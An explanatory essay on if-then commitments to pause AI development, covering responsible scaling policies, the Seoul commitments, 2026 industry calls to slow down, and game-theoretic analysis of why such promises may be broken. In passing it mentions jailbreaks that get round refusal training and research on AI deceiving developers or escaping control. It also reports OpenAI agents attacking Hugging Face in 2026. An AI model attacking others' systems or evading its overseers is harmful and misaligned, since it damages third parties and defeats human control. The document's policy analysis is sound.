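# If-then commitments to pause AI development: agreed early, triggered by later evidence

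## What an if-then commitment is and where the idea came from

An if-then commitment is an artificial intelligence (AI) developer's promise, made in advance, to hold back a future system if it has a specified dangerous capability and the protections it would need are not ready. Holden Karnofsky, who helped shape the idea in 2023, gave it a standard form in a September 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign-policy think tank in Washington: if a model has capability X, risk mitigations Y must be in place, and the developer will delay deployment or development if it needs time to prepare them.

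If-then commitments suit AI because developers learn what a model can do largely by building and testing it. In 2023 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, compared this to a car industry in which any new car model might turn out to have a rocket booster that nobody designed. Such an industry needs a way to detect the booster and a decision, made beforehand, about what to do if one is found.

### The parts of the promise

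AI companies have made most if-then commitments so far, each in its own document. Anthropic has a Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI a Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind a Frontier Safety Framework. "Responsible scaling policy" is also a general name for such policies. The commitments need not be limited to companies. Karnofsky hoped that regulators would eventually enforce them, and one proposal is for states to make them to each other by treaty.

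The trigger is the finding or event that requires the promised response. It is usually a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability that the developer specifies in advance. The finding usually comes from evaluations, which are tests of what a model can do. Karnofsky calls the trigger a "tripwire".

The response requires the developer to have certain safeguards, such as protection against theft or a reliable block on dangerous requests. If it lacks them, it must begin a conditional pause, meaning it stops releasing or developing the model until it has them.

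Under the company policies, the company itself decides whether a model has reached the threshold. It writes the threshold, chooses and runs the tests, and interprets the results. Karnofsky noted that OpenAI and Anthropic planned to show results to their boards and commission outside audits, but he thought the framework's long-run success would depend on a supply of qualified external auditors, which did not then exist. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert review of the evidence on AI risk, still found few external assessments of whether developers comply with their own frameworks, and no standardised audits.

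A conditional pause has no fixed end date. It lasts until the safeguards exist, so a company that commits to one does not know how long it will have to stop. Protection against ordinary thieves might take some months of security work, but safeguards for other abilities could take much longer. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, explains the general idea behind such policies in *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023). The paper considers an AI system that could cause human extinction or automate AI research. Adequate protection in that case might require advances in basic science whose timing is unpredictable, and METR suggested that a developer might commit to an indefinite pause.

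### Karnofsky's example

Karnofsky worked through one case in detail, the worry that a model could stand in for an expert adviser on chemical or biological weapons. Few people have that expertise. He cites an estimate from congressional testimony that about 30,000 people could assemble an influenza virus from a published genome, and adds that others might put the number lower. Hardly any of them want to cause mass death. The shortage of experts has itself been a protection until now, and a model that gave the same advice to anyone who asked would remove it.

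Karnofsky's tripwire is an AI model's ability to advise a malicious novice, interactively, well enough that the novice has a substantial chance of producing and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon. In the paper's notes, he specifies that the novice probably has a college education but no deep relevant expertise, and has perhaps $50,000 and six months to spend. He gives a chance above 10 percent as an example of "substantial". He doesn't define how much damage counts as catastrophic, but he offers the Covid-19 pandemic, with its estimated 7 to 13 million excess deaths, as a point of reference.

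Once a model has this ability, the commitment allows the developer to deploy it only in ways that reliably prevent a determined person from getting the weapons advice. The developer may also store the model only where a terrorist would be very unlikely to obtain its weights, the learned numbers that let anyone who has them run the model.

Neither safeguard is much use without the other. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, but users have found patterns of dialogue, known as jailbreaks, that get round the refusals. Even if a developer prevented every jailbreak, anyone with a copy of the weights could undo the refusal training with a little further training. Strong security protects the weights, but it doesn't stop a customer from getting dangerous answers by asking the right question.

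A developer that cannot provide both safeguards should not deploy the model "or even store" it until it has them. A ban on deployment alone would let a company go on training stronger models and keep them for later. A ban on storage also restricts training, because a company cannot train a model without possessing it, so the company has to stop before it reaches the tripwire. Karnofsky accepts that the rule probably means pausing further development once there are warning signs that the tripwire is close.

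Finding those signs is hard, because the tripwire describes the result of an experiment that nobody could run. The experimenters would have to give novices basic equipment and the model, instruct them to make and release a weapon, and compare their success with that of a group working without the model. Researchers can approximate parts of this by setting laboratory tasks with a harmless organism, or by having a human expert play the AI over a chat channel to learn which steps require help. Most evaluations at the time of the paper were far simpler, such as biology and chemistry questions, and were deliberately easier than the real task. A model that does badly on them is probably far from the tripwire, but a good score is much harder to interpret, since the model may have memorised similar questions, or may answer well on paper and still be a poor adviser in a laboratory. Karnofsky therefore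 proposes a buffer, with the safeguards required once tests suggest the model is close to having the ability. He concedes that probably no test will ever rule the ability out.

For the sake of exposition, he assumes rather than argues that some version of this commitment would do more good than harm. He says that whether any such commitment is wise depends on the details of the risk.

### Adding safeguards, pausing without them, and pausing regardless

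People use "if-then commitment" for promises of quite different strength. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* illustrates the term with a developer that will add enhanced security, deployment controls and real-time monitoring if its model can meaningfully help novices to make weapons. The developer does not promise to pause, nor does it say what it will do if these safeguards are late or do not work.

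As long as safeguards are ready on time, nobody outside the company can tell this promise apart from a promise to pause if they are not ready, because a company that made either promise would test its models, add protections and continue development. The promises differ only when a company has a dangerous model and inadequate protection, which is the one situation the pause is meant for.

The frameworks that the *International AI Safety Report 2026* compares vary considerably in what they commit a company to do. OpenAI's called for halting further development at its "Critical" level until specified safeguards met the standard for that level, and Meta's also called for stopping development at its highest tier. Amazon committed not to release a model publicly without appropriate mitigations, which would pause deployment but not development. Microsoft's highest tiers led to further review and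 mitigation. NVIDIA's framework required a detailed assessment and an independent committee's approval at the highest risk score, but didn't specify an outcome.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) graded twelve developers on whether they had a policy to put development on hold when their controls fell short. Four scored 50 percent, the highest score, and the other eight scored 25 percent or less. Even the top four left gaps. xAI, for example, wrote that it "may temporarily fully shut down the relevant system" if risks were "material and unjustifiable", which leaves the company free to decide both whether the condition holds and whether to act on it. In most of what the industry has published, developers promise safeguards but make at best a weak promise to pause if those safeguards fall short.

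An unconditional pause, by contrast, begins immediately or on a fixed date, regardless of test results. In *Taking control*, Miotti (2023) proposed a similar policy, a global cap on the computing power that anyone may use to train an AI system, which would apply without any finding of danger. Miotti rejected voluntary company commitments as inappropriate and insufficient for a risk of extinction, but supporters of if-then commitments could still agree with him about the ideal policy. A month after publishing its document, METR revised a paragraph because readers feared that it presented conditional pauses as a good substitute for an immediate pause, even if the world could achieve one globally and reliably. Opinions within METR differed on that question. Supporters of the two policies disagree more about what is achievable than about what would be safest.

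### Evidence and reciprocity

A promise to pause can include an evidence condition, which concerns what AI systems can do: "We will stop if our model can guide a novice to a weapon and we cannot prevent it." It can also include a reciprocity condition, which concerns what rivals do: "We will stop for as long as our competitors stop too."

Reciprocity and an evidence trigger can exist separately. Miotti's cap would bind every developer in the world, so it is reciprocal, but it doesn't depend on evidence about any particular model. Karnofsky's weapons example depends only on what the model can do, and its terms don't let a developer continue because a competitor has. Yet elsewhere in the same paper he suggests that early voluntary commitments can contain an escape clause, which would release a developer when a rival outside the commitment is close to building a more capable model. A commitment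 with that clause depends on rivals' progress as well as evidence about the developer's own model, which the one-sentence definition doesn't mention.

A company also needs different information to check each condition. It can test its own model, however imperfectly, but has to judge a competitor's unreleased model from rumour, public releases and whatever the competitor chooses to disclose.

### Where the idea came from

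The policies began at the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit whose evaluation team, ARC Evals, later became METR. METR credits Paul Christiano with much of the intellectual content, and thanks Karnofsky and Chris Painter for help with framing and language. Anthropic was the first major AI company to publish a policy, on 19 September 2023. Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling* says that perhaps the most notable aspect of the policy is its commitment to pause scaling or delay deployment whenever the company's ability to scale outpaces its ability to follow its own safety procedures.

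METR published its account a week later. It listed five things a good policy should cover: the limits beyond which scaling becomes unsafe, the protections a developer needs, the evaluations that give early warning, the response if protections fall behind, and accountability, so that outsiders can check the other four and nobody changes the policy in a hurry. Governments took up the approach almost immediately. A UK government paper for the AI Safety Summit that November recommended that companies set risk thresholds in advance, commit to mitigations at each one, and be prepared to pause if the mitigations were not in place. OpenAI published the first version of its own framework in December.

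The name has a separate history. In *Managing AI Risks in an Era of Rapid Progress*, Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2023) called on major AI companies to lay out "if-then commitments" promptly, to bridge the time until regulation arrived. *Science* published a later version in 2024 as *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*. Karnofsky's acknowledgements say that the term "is due to this paper", most likely meaning theirs rather than his own, since they had used the phrase eleven months before him. Their version of the commitments is narrower than his. Companies were to specify the safety measures they would take if they found red-line capabilities in their systems. The power to pause development appears a paragraph earlier, among the things that governments must be ready to do.

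In May 2024, sixteen organisations made the promise jointly at a summit in Seoul, including Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, France's Mistral AI and China's Zhipu.ai. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) reproduces the text they agreed to. Each organisation undertook to set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable without adequate mitigation, and to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France. If mitigations could not keep the risk below the threshold, the signatories committed, "in the extreme", "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all". More organisations had joined by February 2025, according to the UK government.

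That is a real promise to pause, and a broad one on paper, but it is voluntary. The signatories set their own thresholds, with input from "trusted actors" that might include their home governments "as appropriate". Their approaches may also "evolve", as long as they explain the changes publicly.

In 2024, Karnofsky judged that even the best models were not close to his tripwire, so a company could promise to stop there without giving up anything it was about to sell. But during 2025, several developers announced that new models had set off early warnings, or that they could no longer rule out that the models had crossed a threshold, and applied stronger safeguards as a precaution. Anthropic, the first company to promise a pause, substantially rewrote its policy in February 2026, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*.

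METR, which helped design these commitments, wrote in 2023 that voluntary promises would be insufficient to contain the risks. Karnofsky, another of the designers, warned that nobody should expect such promises, in the long run, to stop companies from racing toward large commercial opportunities. A company that reaches the trigger may have spent billions on the model it promised to hold back, with rivals close behind. It is unclear whether the company would still keep a promise it made when it had much less to lose.

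## The case for agreeing before the danger appears

An if-then commitment requires little of its signer until a model reaches the trigger, and supporters see this delay as a strength. Some of them would have preferred an immediate halt. Karnofsky, who is married to Anthropic's president, wrote in 2023 that the world would pause AI development immediately if it were up to him. But he feared that a campaign for an immediate pause might produce only a partial one. Some countries might stop while researchers moved elsewhere, or governments might ban large training runs but ignore cheaper ways of improving a model. He was much less sure whether a partial pause would be good.

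Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher who helped draft the company's responsible scaling policy (RSP), gave one of the fullest defences of the conditional approach in *RSPs are pauses done right* (2023). He argued that anyone who wants a pause presumably has some idea of what would end it, and should push for that condition to be included in companies' RSPs and later in law. He thought that companies and governments did not know how to respond to a general call to pause, because it didn't specify anything for them to enact.

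### People who disagree about timing can sign the same promise

Experts disagree about whether dangerous AI is two years away, or twenty, or not coming at all. They would have to settle much of that disagreement before they could support an immediate ban, but most can already accept that nobody should build a very dangerous system. Someone who doubts that language models will ever match human abilities expects to lose nothing by agreeing to stop at a level he thinks they will never reach. Karnofsky hoped for support from people who found the risks far-fetched, people who expected safety work to keep up, and people who cared more about the United States staying ahead of other countries. He expected such a broad coalition to make it easier to get well-designed and well-enforced regulation.

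Making a pause conditional adds support mostly from people who do not expect to pause. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a pause would cost any company 50 units. A worried company that puts the chance of the trigger at 90 percent has an expected cost of 0.9 × 50, or 45 units. A sceptical company that puts the chance at 5 percent has an expected cost of 2.5. An immediate pause would cost each of them the full 50, so the condition cuts the sceptical company's expected cost by 95 percent and the worried company's by only 10 percent.

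This makes the sceptic's signature hard to rely on. Suppose signing also brings each company 5 units of goodwill from regulators and staff. The sceptic comes out 2.5 ahead and signs. The worried company comes out 40 behind, so it signs only if it values the safety that a pause would bring at more than 40, and outsiders can infer this from its signature. If the trigger then arrives, the sceptic stands to lose 50, but his signature showed only that signing was worth at least 2.5 to him. He may have signed honestly, because signing never required him to decide whether he would accept a loss of 50.

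Supporters can answer that the evidence that proves the sceptic wrong about the trigger should also change his mind about the danger, so he may come to want the pause he never expected. Karnofsky, more modestly, thought the most valuable step was agreeing that a pause needs preparation at all, since people could revise the conditions later. Neither answer shows that the sceptic would keep his commitment. They are better reasons for using a wide coalition to pass a law, which would bind him whatever he intended, than for relying on his agreement.

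Agreement on the principle can also hide a dispute about where to put the trigger. David Manheim, who favoured a ban on very large models until regulators were ready, doubted that anyone could write a clear criterion for unacceptable risk. He argued that people would have to make value judgements and that nobody knows in advance how new capabilities will arise. A defender of conditional pauses replied that a ban on anything more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, already contains a criterion of unacceptable risk. That seems right, though an inspector can apply a size limit without deciding how dangerous a particular model is.

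### Terms written before anyone knows who will lead

Early negotiators may also find it easier to agree on fair terms. In *The Reason of Rules* (1985), the economists Geoffrey Brennan and James Buchanan argued that people choosing a rule that will last a long time and cover many situations cannot easily foresee whether it will help or hurt them, so they have reason to pick terms they could live with from any position. They called this a veil of uncertainty. It requires only that people cannot see far ahead, unlike John Rawls's better-known veil of ignorance, in which imaginary people choose principles of justice without knowing who they are. In *The Politics of International Regime Formation* (1989), the political scientist Oran Young applied Brennan and Buchanan's idea to international agreements, arguing that governments unsure how they will fare under an arrangement have more reason to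 look for terms that everyone can accept.

How a pause agreement affects a company depends heavily on its place in the race. The leader reaches the trigger first and has to stop, while its rivals may continue until they reach it too. A company that knew it would lead would want a high trigger and a short pause, while one that knew it would trail would want a low trigger and a long pause. A company that doesn't know whether it will lead or trail has reason to choose terms it could accept in either place.

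By 2026 the parties knew more about their relative positions than this argument assumes. The commentator Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, judged that OpenAI and Anthropic dominated the frontier and that others would struggle to catch up. Governments and companies also had firm views about which country was ahead, and were already judging proposed terms by which country they would favour. When Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for slower development in September 2026, he wrote that democracies could slow down only by as much as American companies led their Chinese rivals. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) quotes his warning that projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party would otherwise "pull ahead". Alberto reports that the *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper, called the proposal an attempt to curb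 China's AI development.

Some companies can predict how certain terms would affect them without forecasting the race. Hubinger wanted a lower threshold for models with published weights, because they carry a greater risk of misuse. A developer that publishes its weights can already see that this term would restrict it more than its competitors.

James Fearon, another political scientist, gave a reason why parties may struggle to agree even when all of them would gain. In *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* (1998), he separated bargaining over which deal to adopt from enforcing it later. Parties who expect a long relationship find enforcement easier, because cheating risks many years of cooperation. But they also have reason to bargain harder, because whoever wins a favourable clause will benefit from it for longer. Suppose a clause is worth 2 units a year to one party,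 which would lose 10 units by delaying the agreement until it got its way. If the agreement will last three years, the clause is worth 6 and the party should give in. If it will last twenty years, the clause is worth 40 and the party gains more by holding out. When both sides reason this way, they may delay for a long time or never sign.

Brennan and Buchanan thought that a rule's durability made agreement easier, whereas Fearon thought it could make agreement harder. Who is right in a given case depends largely on what the parties know. A company cannot gain by holding out for a clause if it can't tell which clause favours it. AI companies may be unsure who will lead in five years, but they know how good their security is and whether they publish their weights. They will therefore probably agree quickly that some danger would justify a pause, and argue for much longer about thresholds, tests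 and safeguards. The sixteen signatories at Seoul avoided that argument by letting each organisation set its own thresholds and change its approach later, which left them little to enforce against each other.

### Better models to study, closer to the danger

A pause that starts later gives safety researchers more capable models to study. Researchers can learn only so much from weak models about how an AI system might deceive its developers or escape their control. Supporters add that an early pause may create an overhang problem, in which chips and training methods keep improving while developers hold back, and progress is unusually fast when they resume.

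The value of waiting to pause depends on how much researchers can still learn from the models they have. In 2023, Karnofsky thought there was already a huge amount to learn from them. In 2026, Amodei called that year's models "an almost endless gold mine of insight" (quoted in The Indian Express, *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*). He believed that an extra year or two of study, before models reach critical levels of capability, could greatly reduce the risk, which is an argument for slowing down at this stage. A supporter of waiting could respond that some behaviour appears only in stronger systems. Researchers in 2023, for example, had nothing like the OpenAI agents that attacked the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026.

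Waiting is also risky, because a more capable model is more dangerous to own. Anyone who stole its weights could keep improving it after the developer had paused. Developers can also use a stronger model to build its successor, which Amodei gave as one of his reasons for wanting a slower pace. If he is right, each step in capability may leave less time for research than the last.

Critics call this approach racing to the brink and hoping to stop there. They worry that tests may miss a dangerous ability until the model is well past the trigger, and that a company will struggle to stop once its staff, investors and data centres all depend on continuing. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI safety, has a related complaint about Anthropic's strategy of competing at the frontier to set a good example. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), he argues that the company's example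 leads others to improve their safety practices but also to race harder toward superintelligence, and he considers even the best of those practices badly inadequate.

Developers were racing before anyone proposed an if-then commitment, and a promise to stop late is better than no promise if they keep it. Designers can also set the trigger well before the point of danger. One suggestion in 2023 was to pause as soon as any AI agent passed ten of ARC Evals' tasks for testing whether an agent could copy and sustain itself without human help.

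But an earlier trigger weakens the other arguments for a conditional pause. If the sceptic in the example now thinks there is a 60 percent chance of meeting the trigger, his expected loss rises from 2.5 to 30, and he may refuse to sign. The pause would also begin when models are weaker, leaving researchers less to study. The designers have to decide how much support and research to give up for a wider margin of safety.

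### Whether evidence makes people willing to pause

Supporters expect people to become more willing to pause as models improve and the risks become easier to see. A pause that began later could then last longer and might leave more time for research that must be done step by step, although the defender who answered Manheim was very uncertain about this. Young listed outside shocks and crises among the things that help governments reach agreement, which gives some support to the expectation that willingness to pause will grow.

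Manheim objected that governments cannot produce an agreement as soon as they want one. He wrote in 2023 that climate treaties take a decade or more to convene, and that talks between two nuclear powers take years to begin and another three or four to finish. He expected alarm about AI to speed things up, as Covid-19 did for vaccines, but thought this was a reason to begin at once. He proposed a pause that would start in two years and last until there was a treaty. The defender of conditional pauses replied that he also wanted people to push for one immediately. The two therefore agreed about when to start negotiating, and differed mainly on whether to ban very large models in the meantime. The delays Manheim described are a serious problem only for people who would wait for the evidence before negotiating.

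The events of 2026 allow a partial test. On 28 July, about two weeks after the attack on Hugging Face, employees of the leading AI companies published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". Simon Willison, a software developer and blogger, reports 1,324 signatures, including those of Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* points out that the letter does not call for a stop or a pause. Nolan's *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026) reports that the signatories wanted to be able to slow down if it ever became necessary. OpenAI likewise said that the world might need to pace AI "at some point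 in the future", in a statement that Mowshowitz reprints in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*.

The letter fits the case for early agreement, because the signatories wanted to prepare for a slowdown before anyone had to decide on one. It also suggests that little preparation had been done. If the tools still had to be developed in July 2026, a company that reached its trigger that summer could have stopped its own work but would have had no reliable way to get its rivals to stop. The signatories acknowledged that slowing down alone was not viable for any company, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

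Six weeks later the heads of the companies went further. Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that he had become convinced "over the last few months" that developers must slow the rate at which they improve their models. Within nine hours, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman, Google DeepMind's co-founder Demis Hassabis, and Elon Musk, whose company makes the Grok models, had publicly supported him. According to Berkowitz, Musk's endorsement shocked people who follow AI.

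It is hard to know how much of this came from the evidence. Amodei cited the Hugging Face attack as one of his two reasons. But the statements came 51 days before the midterm elections, and Berkowitz suggests the industry may have been trying to avoid a crackdown on terms it had not chosen. David Sacks, a former Trump official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, everyone would know the appeal was "just another bid for regulatory capture", an attempt by leading companies to get rules that suit them.

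Two days after Amodei's essay, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it* that President Trump had told journalists that whoever wins with AI wins. But in an AP-NORC survey of 2,140 American adults later that month, 64 percent thought AI was developing too quickly, and 67 percent disapproved of Trump's handling of it. In December, IBTimes UK's *Bill O'Reilly Says Trump Is 'Not Scared' of AI* (2026), which gives these figures, still described him as favouring voluntary safeguards over stricter federal rules.

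People who build AI did become more willing to slow down, at least in what they said publicly, but the president whose help they had asked for did not. One reason may be that evidence that AI is dangerous is often also evidence that it is powerful. AI agents that can break into another company's computers are alarming, but a government would also hate a rival to have them first, so the same incident can persuade an engineer to slow down and a president to speed up. Supporters of conditional pauses have tended to assume that better evidence would push everyone in the same direction.

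Given the evidence, the two companies also proposed if-then commitments, on a larger scale, rather than an immediate halt. On 30 November Amodei proposed, among other rules, that the law could stop a company from training or releasing a model that had passed a set capability level without matching safeguards. The same day, Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, proposed a series of capability levels, with each company required to prove its safeguards for a level before moving up to it. UA.News' *OpenAI 和 Anthropic 提议放缓人工智能的发展* describes both plans and notes that OpenAI did not say what would happen to a company that broke the rules. Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, disagreed that the industry needed to slow down at all. Pressure for new restrictions was growing in Washington, where the balance of power was about to shift, according to Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays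 model training, urges AI guardrails*.

### Nobody gives up what they already do

Hubinger observed that companies and governments are generally much more willing to give up value they might have in the future than value they already have. A responsible scaling policy (RSP) put only future products at risk, whereas a ban on existing systems would have taken away products companies were already selling.

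He also expected small early successes to lead to larger ones. He noted that American presidents tend to gain influence when they get laws through Congress, and he thought AI safety campaigners could gain it in the same way. If 80 percent of companies had committed to a standard and the rest were pressing ahead without it, the obvious remedy would be for the government to make the standard compulsory.

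A reader who returned to the essay in early 2025 saw no likely path to that 80 percent if dangerous systems were only a few years away. Even Anthropic had not yet written the requirements for the next tier of its policy, and the political climate made durable regulation unlikely. The reader thought "pauses done right" was the wrong description for voluntary RSPs, though it might roughly fit RSPs that governments enforced through international regulation. Hubinger replied that government regulation had been the second step of his plan from the start.

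Hubinger and Amodei mostly agreed about what a company's promise could achieve alone. Hubinger's plan needed governments to take over before keeping the promise became expensive, and the US federal government had not done so by December 2026. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that Amodei wrote in November 2026 that the only way to ensure widespread compliance was to put the rules into law.

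Meanwhile, companies were about to train the models that had seemed distant in 2023. OpenAI delayed training its most powerful models in September 2026, and Anthropic put off training its next one from November until at least January. Lotz writes that both companies acknowledged that slowing down put them at a competitive disadvantage. Anthropic had gone public only eleven days before it announced the delay, so it would also have to justify a longer one to shareholders.

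## Why a party may break a promise it was right to make

A company can sincerely promise to pause, and be right to make that promise, yet still do better by breaking it once a model meets the trigger. Economists call this time inconsistency. A plan that is best for its maker at the start is no longer best when the time comes to carry it out, even if the maker has learned nothing new.

Kydland and Prescott (1977), in *Rules Rather than Discretion*, gave the example of a government that wants nobody to build houses on a flood plain. It could announce that it will never build dams or levees there, and people who believed this would live elsewhere. But people know that once the houses exist, the government will want to protect them. So unless the law forbids building there, people build the houses, and the government then builds the levees. Patents raise the same problem. Once an invention exists,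 the public would gain if anyone could copy it, but if a government cancelled patents for this reason, people would soon invent less.

In the general version of the argument, people act in the first period partly on what they expect the government to do in the second. By the second period they have already acted, so a government that picks the best policy from that point on ignores how those expectations affected them earlier. It ends up worse off than if it had been held to its original plan, unless the expectations didn't affect what people did or their actions didn't affect the result. Kydland and Prescott stress that this can happen even to a government that weighs the whole future correctly at every step.

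A company also gets much of the benefit of a promise to pause before it has to pause. The promise may persuade a rival to sign, a regulator to wait or a worried researcher to take a job. By the time a model meets the trigger, these people have already acted, and the company has benefited whether or not it then pauses.

A company may also break a promise because it has learned that the promise was a bad one. Karnofsky (2026), who had by then joined Anthropic and led the rewriting of its policy, defends looser commitments largely on this ground in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He argues that AI changes so fast that a rigid rule can bind a company to something that no longer helps safety. Kydland and Prescott's problem, by contrast, arises even if nobody learns anything unexpected. Outsiders will often struggle to tell which of these reasons led a company to break its promise, because a company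 that just wants to continue can also claim to have learned something.

Being unable to make a binding promise can hurt the person who wants to make it. The economist Thomas Schelling illustrated this in his 1960 book *The Strategy of Conflict* with a kidnapper who loses his nerve. The kidnapper would like to free his victim but fears that the victim will go to the police. The victim promises silence, but both know he will have no reason to keep quiet once he is free. Schelling suggested that the victim might confess to something that would expose him to blackmail, or commit such an act in front of the kidnapper. The kidnapper could then punish the victim for talking, so he can believe the promise and release him.

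### What signing is worth

Suppose two AI companies are considering an agreement to pause if their models meet a trigger, and there is a 10 percent chance that the models ever will. The table shows invented payoffs to one company if the trigger is met, relative to what it would get if both kept racing.

| | Rival pauses | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Company pauses** | +30 | −40 |
| **Company races** | +60 | 0 |

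If both companies will keep the agreement, signing is worth 0.1 × 30, or 3 units, to each of them. But once the trigger arrives, each does better by racing, whatever the other does. A company that races gets 60 instead of 30 if its rival pauses, and 0 instead of −40 if its rival races. Both companies therefore race and get 0. If they foresee this when they sign, the agreement is worth nothing to either.

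Game theorists call this pattern a prisoner's dilemma. Each side gains by defecting, whatever the other does, yet both would be better off if neither defected than if both did. At signing, each company would give up as much as 3 units to bind them both to the agreement, but after the trigger, either would give up as much as 30 to get out while the other stayed in.

### Whether anyone can sincerely make such a promise

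A company that understood this might wonder whether it could even intend to pause. *The Toxin Puzzle* (Kavka, 1983) raises this question with a thought experiment. A billionaire offers someone a million dollars to intend, at midnight tonight, to drink a vial of toxin tomorrow afternoon. The toxin causes a day of painful illness but no lasting harm. A brain scanner checks the intention at midnight, the money arrives in the morning, and the recipient is then free to change his mind.

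Most people would accept a day's illness for a million dollars. But by the afternoon the money is either in the bank or not, and drinking the toxin cannot change that. A person who sees this in advance expects not to drink, and so doesn't really intend to. The offer rules out tricks such as hiring a hit man to enforce the plan, agreeing to forfeit one's fortune for not drinking, or paying a hypnotist to implant the intention. Kavka concluded that people cannot always form an intention just because having it would benefit them. Their reasons for acting limit what they can intend, much as evidence limits what they can believe.

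The philosopher David Gauthier disagreed, and thought that a rational person would drink. *Assure and Threaten* (Gauthier, 1994) argues that a way of making decisions should be judged by everything it leads to, including the promises it allows a person to make sincerely. Someone who carries out an intention to drink can win the million and is ill for only a day, which leaves them better off overall than someone who always does whatever is best from now on and so cannot win.

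Gauthier thought a person should keep a promise as long as doing so still leaves him better off than if he had never made it. In the signing example, a company whose rival also pauses gets 30 by pausing, compared with 0 without an agreement, so it should keep its word. If the rival races, pausing leaves the company at −40, and Gauthier would release it from its promise. He would also release the sceptical company described earlier, which gained 5 units of goodwill by signing but would later lose 50 by pausing.

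Gauthier noticed that his test causes trouble when chance affects how a promise turns out for the person who made it. He imagined a farmer who wants help with his harvest and offers to help his neighbour in return. The exchange has an 80 percent chance of being worth 8 to the farmer and a 20 percent chance of being worth nothing, while harvesting alone is worth 5. On average the exchange is worth 6.4, so he has good reason to offer it. But if he is unlucky, he will be worse off than if he had never promised, and the test releases him from his promise.

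The neighbour can work this out too. He would get 10 if the farmer's help were certain, but at 80 percent it is worth only 8, and he can get 9 by refusing the deal, so he refuses. An if-then commitment has much the same structure, with the trigger in place of the bad luck. If rivals or regulators expect the company to consider itself released when the trigger arrives, they have little reason to offer anything in return for its promise.

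Gauthier once held that people should keep any promise that was reasonable given what they knew when they made it. He gave this up because it could require someone to carry out a plan they now knew would be a disaster. He partly solved the problem by judging a whole policy of keeping promises rather than each promise separately. On this view, a company that has gained 200 units over the years from its reputation for honesty could keep a promise that loses it 50, because it would still be ahead. But it could not sincerely promise a pause that might lose it more than its reputation had ever gained it.

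Other philosophers have rejected Gauthier's solution. Levy, in *On the Rationalist Solution to Gregory Kavka's Toxin Puzzle*, argues that a good reason to form an intention does not become a good reason to act on it. Mele (1996) also criticizes the solution in *Rational Intentions and the Toxin Puzzle*. *So why can't you intend to drink the toxin?* reports wide but not universal agreement that an ordinary rational person could not form the intention just by deciding to.

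Unlike the drinker in Kavka's toxin puzzle, companies are allowed to arrange outside penalties for breaking their word, which makes their problem easier. But it is harder in other ways. Rivals have no brain scanner to read a company's intentions, so even a company that reasons as Gauthier recommends has to convince them that it does. The executives in charge when the trigger is met may also not be the ones who made the promise, and they may feel no more bound by it than a new government feels by its predecessor's plans.

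### When future dealings make it worth keeping

Companies deal with each other, their regulators and their customers repeatedly, so a company that breaks a promise may earn less later. Suppose two companies each earn C in every period in which both keep their promises. A company that breaks its promise earns a larger amount, D, in that period. Others then punish it, for example by ending their cooperation, and it earns only P in every later period. The discount factor, δ, is the value today of one unit earned next period, and it is close to 1 for a patient company.

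Keeping the promise is worth C + δC + δ²C and so on, which adds up to C/(1 − δ). Breaking it is worth D now and P in every later period, or D + δP/(1 − δ). The company does at least as well by keeping its word if

C/(1 − δ) ≥ D + δP/(1 − δ).

Multiplying through by (1 − δ) and collecting the terms in δ gives

δ ≥ (D − C)/(D − P).

When C = 3 and P = 1, the required discount factor is 1/3 if a defector would earn 4, so even a rather impatient company will cooperate. If a defector would earn 20, the required factor rises to 17/19, or about 0.89.

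A company's record of keeping its promises can therefore mislead its rivals. With a discount factor of 0.7, the company would keep its promises for years while the temptation was 4, then break one the first time the temptation was 20. Rivals could not have learned from those years what it would do when a model became far more valuable than any it had held back before.

The discount factor must also reflect the chance that dealings will end. Suppose a company values next year's earnings at 95 percent of this year's, but sees a 10 percent chance each year that somebody will win the race and the agreement will no longer matter. Its effective discount factor is 0.95 × 0.9, or about 0.86. This is high enough for the company to resist a temptation of 4, but not one of 20.

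A company that defects may also escape punishment, perhaps because the model it refused to hold back puts it too far ahead for anyone to hurt it. Suppose it escapes with probability q and, if it does, earns 10 in every later period. Its expected earnings in each of those periods are then 10q + (1 − q), or 1 + 9q. With D = 20, a 10 percent chance of escape raises the required discount factor from about 0.89 to 0.94. When q reaches 2/9, the company can expect to earn 3 in each later period, the same as if it had kept its word, on top of its initial gain from defecting.

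Above 2/9, no degree of patience is enough to prevent defection. Patience makes defection more attractive, because a patient company cares more about the years of high earnings that might follow if it succeeds. People who hope AI companies will behave better if they think further ahead are assuming the companies expect to be punished.

### When pausing or racing changes who is strong

Political scientists have studied the same difficulty as a cause of war. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist explanations for war*, showed that under very broad conditions there is some settlement both sides would prefer to a costly war. One reason he gave why rational states may still fight is that they cannot trust each other to keep the settlement, which is a commitment problem.

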